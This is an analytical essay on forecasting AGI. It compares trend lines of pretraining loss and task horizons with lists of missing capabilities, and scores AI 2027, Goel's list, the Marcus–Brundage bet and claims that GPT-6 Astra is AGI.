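In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published a record that allows a test of both views. It gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. If the sample has $N$ tokens and the model gives the $i$-th one a probability of $p_i$, the loss is

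$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

This number is also called log-perplexity. A model with a loss of $L$ gives the correct next token a typical probability of $e^{-L}$, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in this field.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful written-out reasoning |
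| Unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the record for METR with two straight lines. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A forecaster who extended the first line, at 0.022 a year, would have expected the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 to take nearly seven years, until around the start of 2030. OpenAI got there years earlier, in 2026. The timing of the next step, from 0.76 to 0.69, is just as uncertain, since it would take about five months at the new pace and more than three years at the old one.

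The old line was also a poor guide to what models could do. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their scores on the company's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

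#### Why the line bent

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the stored-up ideas and use computing power that it hadn't been able to use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation to beat.

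If gw is right, the bend is a wall in Goel's sense, and the pace of 2026 won't last, because a company can use up a backlog only once. If AI is increasingly inventing better training methods, the pace could continue or rise. So far, OpenAI's emphasis on long-term investment supports gw's account of the bend. But Pachocki thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

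The bend could also be partly an artefact. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss. Zvi doubts that this explains the shape. The change came in 2024, two years before the bend, so it probably didn't cause the fall in 2026.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence against the belief that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. That belief was a trend forecast, and it looked reasonable given the flat years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

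The record therefore supports Goel's doubts about smooth lines. It supports counting missing capabilities less clearly, because a list of them wouldn't have predicted the bend either. OpenAI's repeated disappointments with pretraining runs are a problem inside one company, and nobody would list them among the requirements for intelligence. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but predicting particular abilities from loss is still guesswork. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels, and doesn't know what will appear at 0.69.

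### Adding up the gaps in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a forecast that counted gaps explicitly. In it, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.

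One of their methods, "benchmarks and gaps", first estimated when models would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take experts about eight hours. It then added the time needed to close each gap between doing well on that test and doing the whole job. The table lists the gaps, with invented durations to illustrate the calculation.

| Gap | What the system still has to do | Months (invented) |
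|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take a person a month or more | 17 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in very large codebases | 3 |
| Feedback loops | Work without outside tests or scores | 6 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1 |
| Specialisation | Master the skills peculiar to leading AI companies | 2 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this fast and cheaply enough | 6 |
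| Other difficulties | Whatever the list has missed | 5 |
| Total | | 40 |

Each duration is the extra time needed after the earlier gaps have closed, at today's pace of research. But AI should speed up research along the way. If the average pace is 1.6 times today's, 40 months become 25, so if AI saturated the benchmark in June 2026, the superhuman coder would arrive in July 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic gave each gap a range of durations and ran many simulations. By this method, Lifland's median date was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027, and each thought the true date was likely to be somewhat later.

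#### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long criticism. It concentrated on the time horizon, which is the largest gap in the method and also the basis of Lifland and Jurkovic's other forecast. They gave considerable weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

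$$D\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

months. However large $n$ becomes, this never exceeds $10D$, so the horizon becomes infinite within a fixed time. With a first doubling of five months, that happens after 50 months.

titotal objected that such a curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 27 months on this curve. Starting from one second, which is 3,600 times shorter, takes only 16 months more. On an ordinary exponential with the same five-month doubling, the lower start would add 59 months. titotal also thought that the durations of the other gaps were largely guesses, and showed that several quite different curves fitted the few data points about equally well.

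In his reply, Lifland accepted some of the technical points but defended the upward bend. He argued that people can work on a project of almost any length, so a machine that could do everything people can would have no finite horizon, and the curve must therefore become steeper at some point. This is a good argument for a bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts. Making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before assumes that it starts immediately.

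In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the method with a new model. The new model had no separate list of gaps, and was based on METR's time horizons and a more detailed account of how research improves AI. Its forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the previous one, mainly because the project expected less help from AI before that point.

#### How the forecast is doing

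The original dates haven't arrived yet, so events can only partly test the forecast. Zvi takes METR's finding about Anthropic to mean that reality is several months ahead of the scenario. In a post on AI research, he reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam concludes the opposite from OpenAI's records of real work, in which progress fell behind both the scenario and METR's trend.

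They concern different gaps. On Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, cost already looks manageable, but working without feedback still seems difficult. A single overall date hides this unevenness, while the list of gaps shows where the forecast is too early and where it is too late.

The method was partly trend extrapolation, since its largest item was an extended trend. Most criticism of the method was about the shape of that curve.

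### One breakthrough short

In a simpler count that AI Frontiers published in October 2025, every gap except long-term memory storage needed only ordinary engineering. Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

A system with perfect scores on the other nine abilities would still need more than half the marks for memory storage to pass 95%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on when somebody solves memory storage, and progress on the other abilities can't make the date any earlier than that.

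So far, the sorting looks good where it can be checked. Khoja and Hiscott blamed perception for models' trouble with visual puzzles, partly because enlarging the ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic had lowered models' scores. They expected normal development to fix this, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% within a year.

Memory has developed differently than they expected. There has been no public breakthrough, but agents have begun to benefit from practice by keeping better notes. Whether that earns points depends on whether a grader treats a notes file as part of the system or as an outside tool, so a system that an employer finds quite good at remembering could still score zero on memory.

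The dates have barely been tested. If the chance of success were the same every year until the end of 2028, Khoja's forecast would imply about a 23% chance by the end of 2026. No company seems to have announced such a score, but that is likely even if the forecast is right.

Counting missing capabilities can also produce very late dates. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. It concludes that reaching AGI will take as long as solving them all, which is hard to predict. A related forecast, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, relies partly on leading models' poor results on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2. Those results are now out of date, so the forecast needs other support, though it could still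 prove right.

These lists overlap heavily with Khoja and Hiscott's. The forecasters disagree about how long each item will take, which can't be determined from a list.

### Goel's list after eighteen months

Goel gave no dates, so only the choice of items can be scored. The Astra scores below for mathematics and computer use come from OpenAI and were collected by the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers. The count of agents comes from Live Science's September 2026 report on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

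| Goel's item | Result by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic reasoning | Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems | Largely achieved |
| Bayesian reasoning | The best agent of spring 2026 put the true outcome first on 25% of news questions | Unclear without a human score |
| Information seeking | Astra explored unfamiliar games efficiently, but models mostly failed at finance work that involved searching 2,000 files | Partly achieved |
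| Tool use | Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer | Mostly achieved |
| Memory for long input | Practice began to help agents at a board game | Partly achieved |
| Long-horizon output | METR's estimate for Astra is about a working week at 50% success | Far short of a year |
| Multi-agent systems | About 10,000 agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours | Achieved for some checkable problems |

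Goel's target for action horizons is a year, so a trend can be applied to this item on the list. A working year is about 50 working weeks, so going from a week to a year takes about 5.6 doublings. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach a year around the middle of 2028. At the original pace of seven months, they would reach it around the end of 2029. Both dates are for well-specified tasks and a 50% success rate, so they are probably too early for the agent Goel describes.

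Multi-agent work is less advanced in ordinary use than the Navier–Stokes result suggests. Willison (2026) quotes a review by the developer Theo Browne, who found that GPT-6.2 Astra could manage many subagents on long tasks. But when Browne asked it to make a new level for a video game, it stopped after two hours with a question no user could have answered, about which of two obscurely named clips a reviewer should write to.

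#### How the lists went wrong

A forecast will be too late if it includes waiting for a capability that turns out to be unnecessary. None of Goel's items has clearly turned out that way, but other lists have probably contained some that did. Khoja and Hiscott thought a system would need a dedicated form of long-term memory, perhaps with lasting changes to its weights, but agents improved with practice without any such changes. Learning from video hasn't been necessary for mathematics or programming, though a household robot might well need it.

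Some missing capabilities arrived sooner than people expected, which has the same effect on the date. Goel had left intelligence for Part II, which is unpublished, yet fifteen months after the post, Astra was using fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. The games cover only a small part of what Goel meant by intelligence, so most of that item remains on the list. But the result shows that part of "the future" can arrive before "the frontier" is complete.

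A forecast based on a list of missing capabilities will be too early if the list omits an obstacle. None of Goel's headings covers noticing one's own mistakes, which now looks like a large part of the difficulty with long jobs. Three months after the post, Sinha and colleagues, including Goel, found that a model's earlier errors make it more likely to err again. Lifland and Jurkovic came closer by listing work without feedback, probably because they asked what a particular job would involve. They also allowed time for difficulties they had missed, which is a sensible precaution for any list.

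The main advantage of trend lines for forecasting is that they can capture the effects of unlisted obstacles, because past progress already includes the time researchers spent on surprises. They don't show which ability will arrive, whereas a list at least identifies candidates. Over the past eighteen months, a recent trend forecast task length well, but no trend or list predicted the sudden fall in pretraining loss. The evidence favours using trends to forecast the overall pace over a year or two, and lists to work out which capabilities will still be missing at that pace.

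### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten tasks at the end of 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Eight successes would win the bet for Brundage. A cautious reading of the evidence so far sorts the tasks as follows:

| Evidence in December 2026 | Tasks |
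|---|---|
| Strong | Turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check |
| Partial | Learn almost any new video game within hours; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description; make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery |
| No decisive public test | Follow a new film; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write biographies without inventing facts; write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
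| No recognised example | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay |

Astra helped formalise and check the Navier–Stokes result, which is good evidence for the task on proofs. The evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, whose games are simpler than most commercial ones. The difficult part of the programming task is Marcus and Brundage's requirement that it be done "reliably". A model that completes week-long projects half of the time doesn't meet that requirement.

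The Nobel task shows how much can depend on the judges. OpenAI's models solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and solving a problem doesn't necessarily change how people in a field think. Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a major prize. A system that fails all three can complete at most seven tasks, so Brundage can't win unless it completes at least one of them.

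This list works better than most as a test of forecasts because it has a deadline and a pass mark, and because a sceptic and an optimist both accepted it before they knew the outcome. It was never meant to describe the parts of intelligence, and most people would fail most of the tasks. It would also be a poor guide for research, since failing to write a great screenplay doesn't show what the system lacks.

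### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

Brockman called OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era". He said that people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither named a definition, a test or a level of evidence that would settle the matter.

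On 10 September the society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation; the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen; and Nilsson's Employment Test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid for. The society found that none of the tests is generally accepted.

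How well Astra supports Brockman's claim depends largely on the test used for AGI. The support is strongest if AGI means learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. The claim looks weak under OpenAI's older definition, which is based on economically valuable work, because Astra completed only 41.4% of AutomationBench. The coffee test doesn't apply to Astra without a robot.

The society also asked which system the claim was about. A stronger internal model had found the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Together, these results show what OpenAI can do, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on Astra's own abilities. The same problem applies to any list of missing capabilities, because a company could tick off every item using a different model for each and still not have one agent that combines them.

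Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks. Whatever their faults, he and Brundage had written them down more than a year and a half before Astra came out, so nobody could have chosen them to suit its results. Huang and Brockman could also have said in advance what a model would have to do for them to call it AGI.
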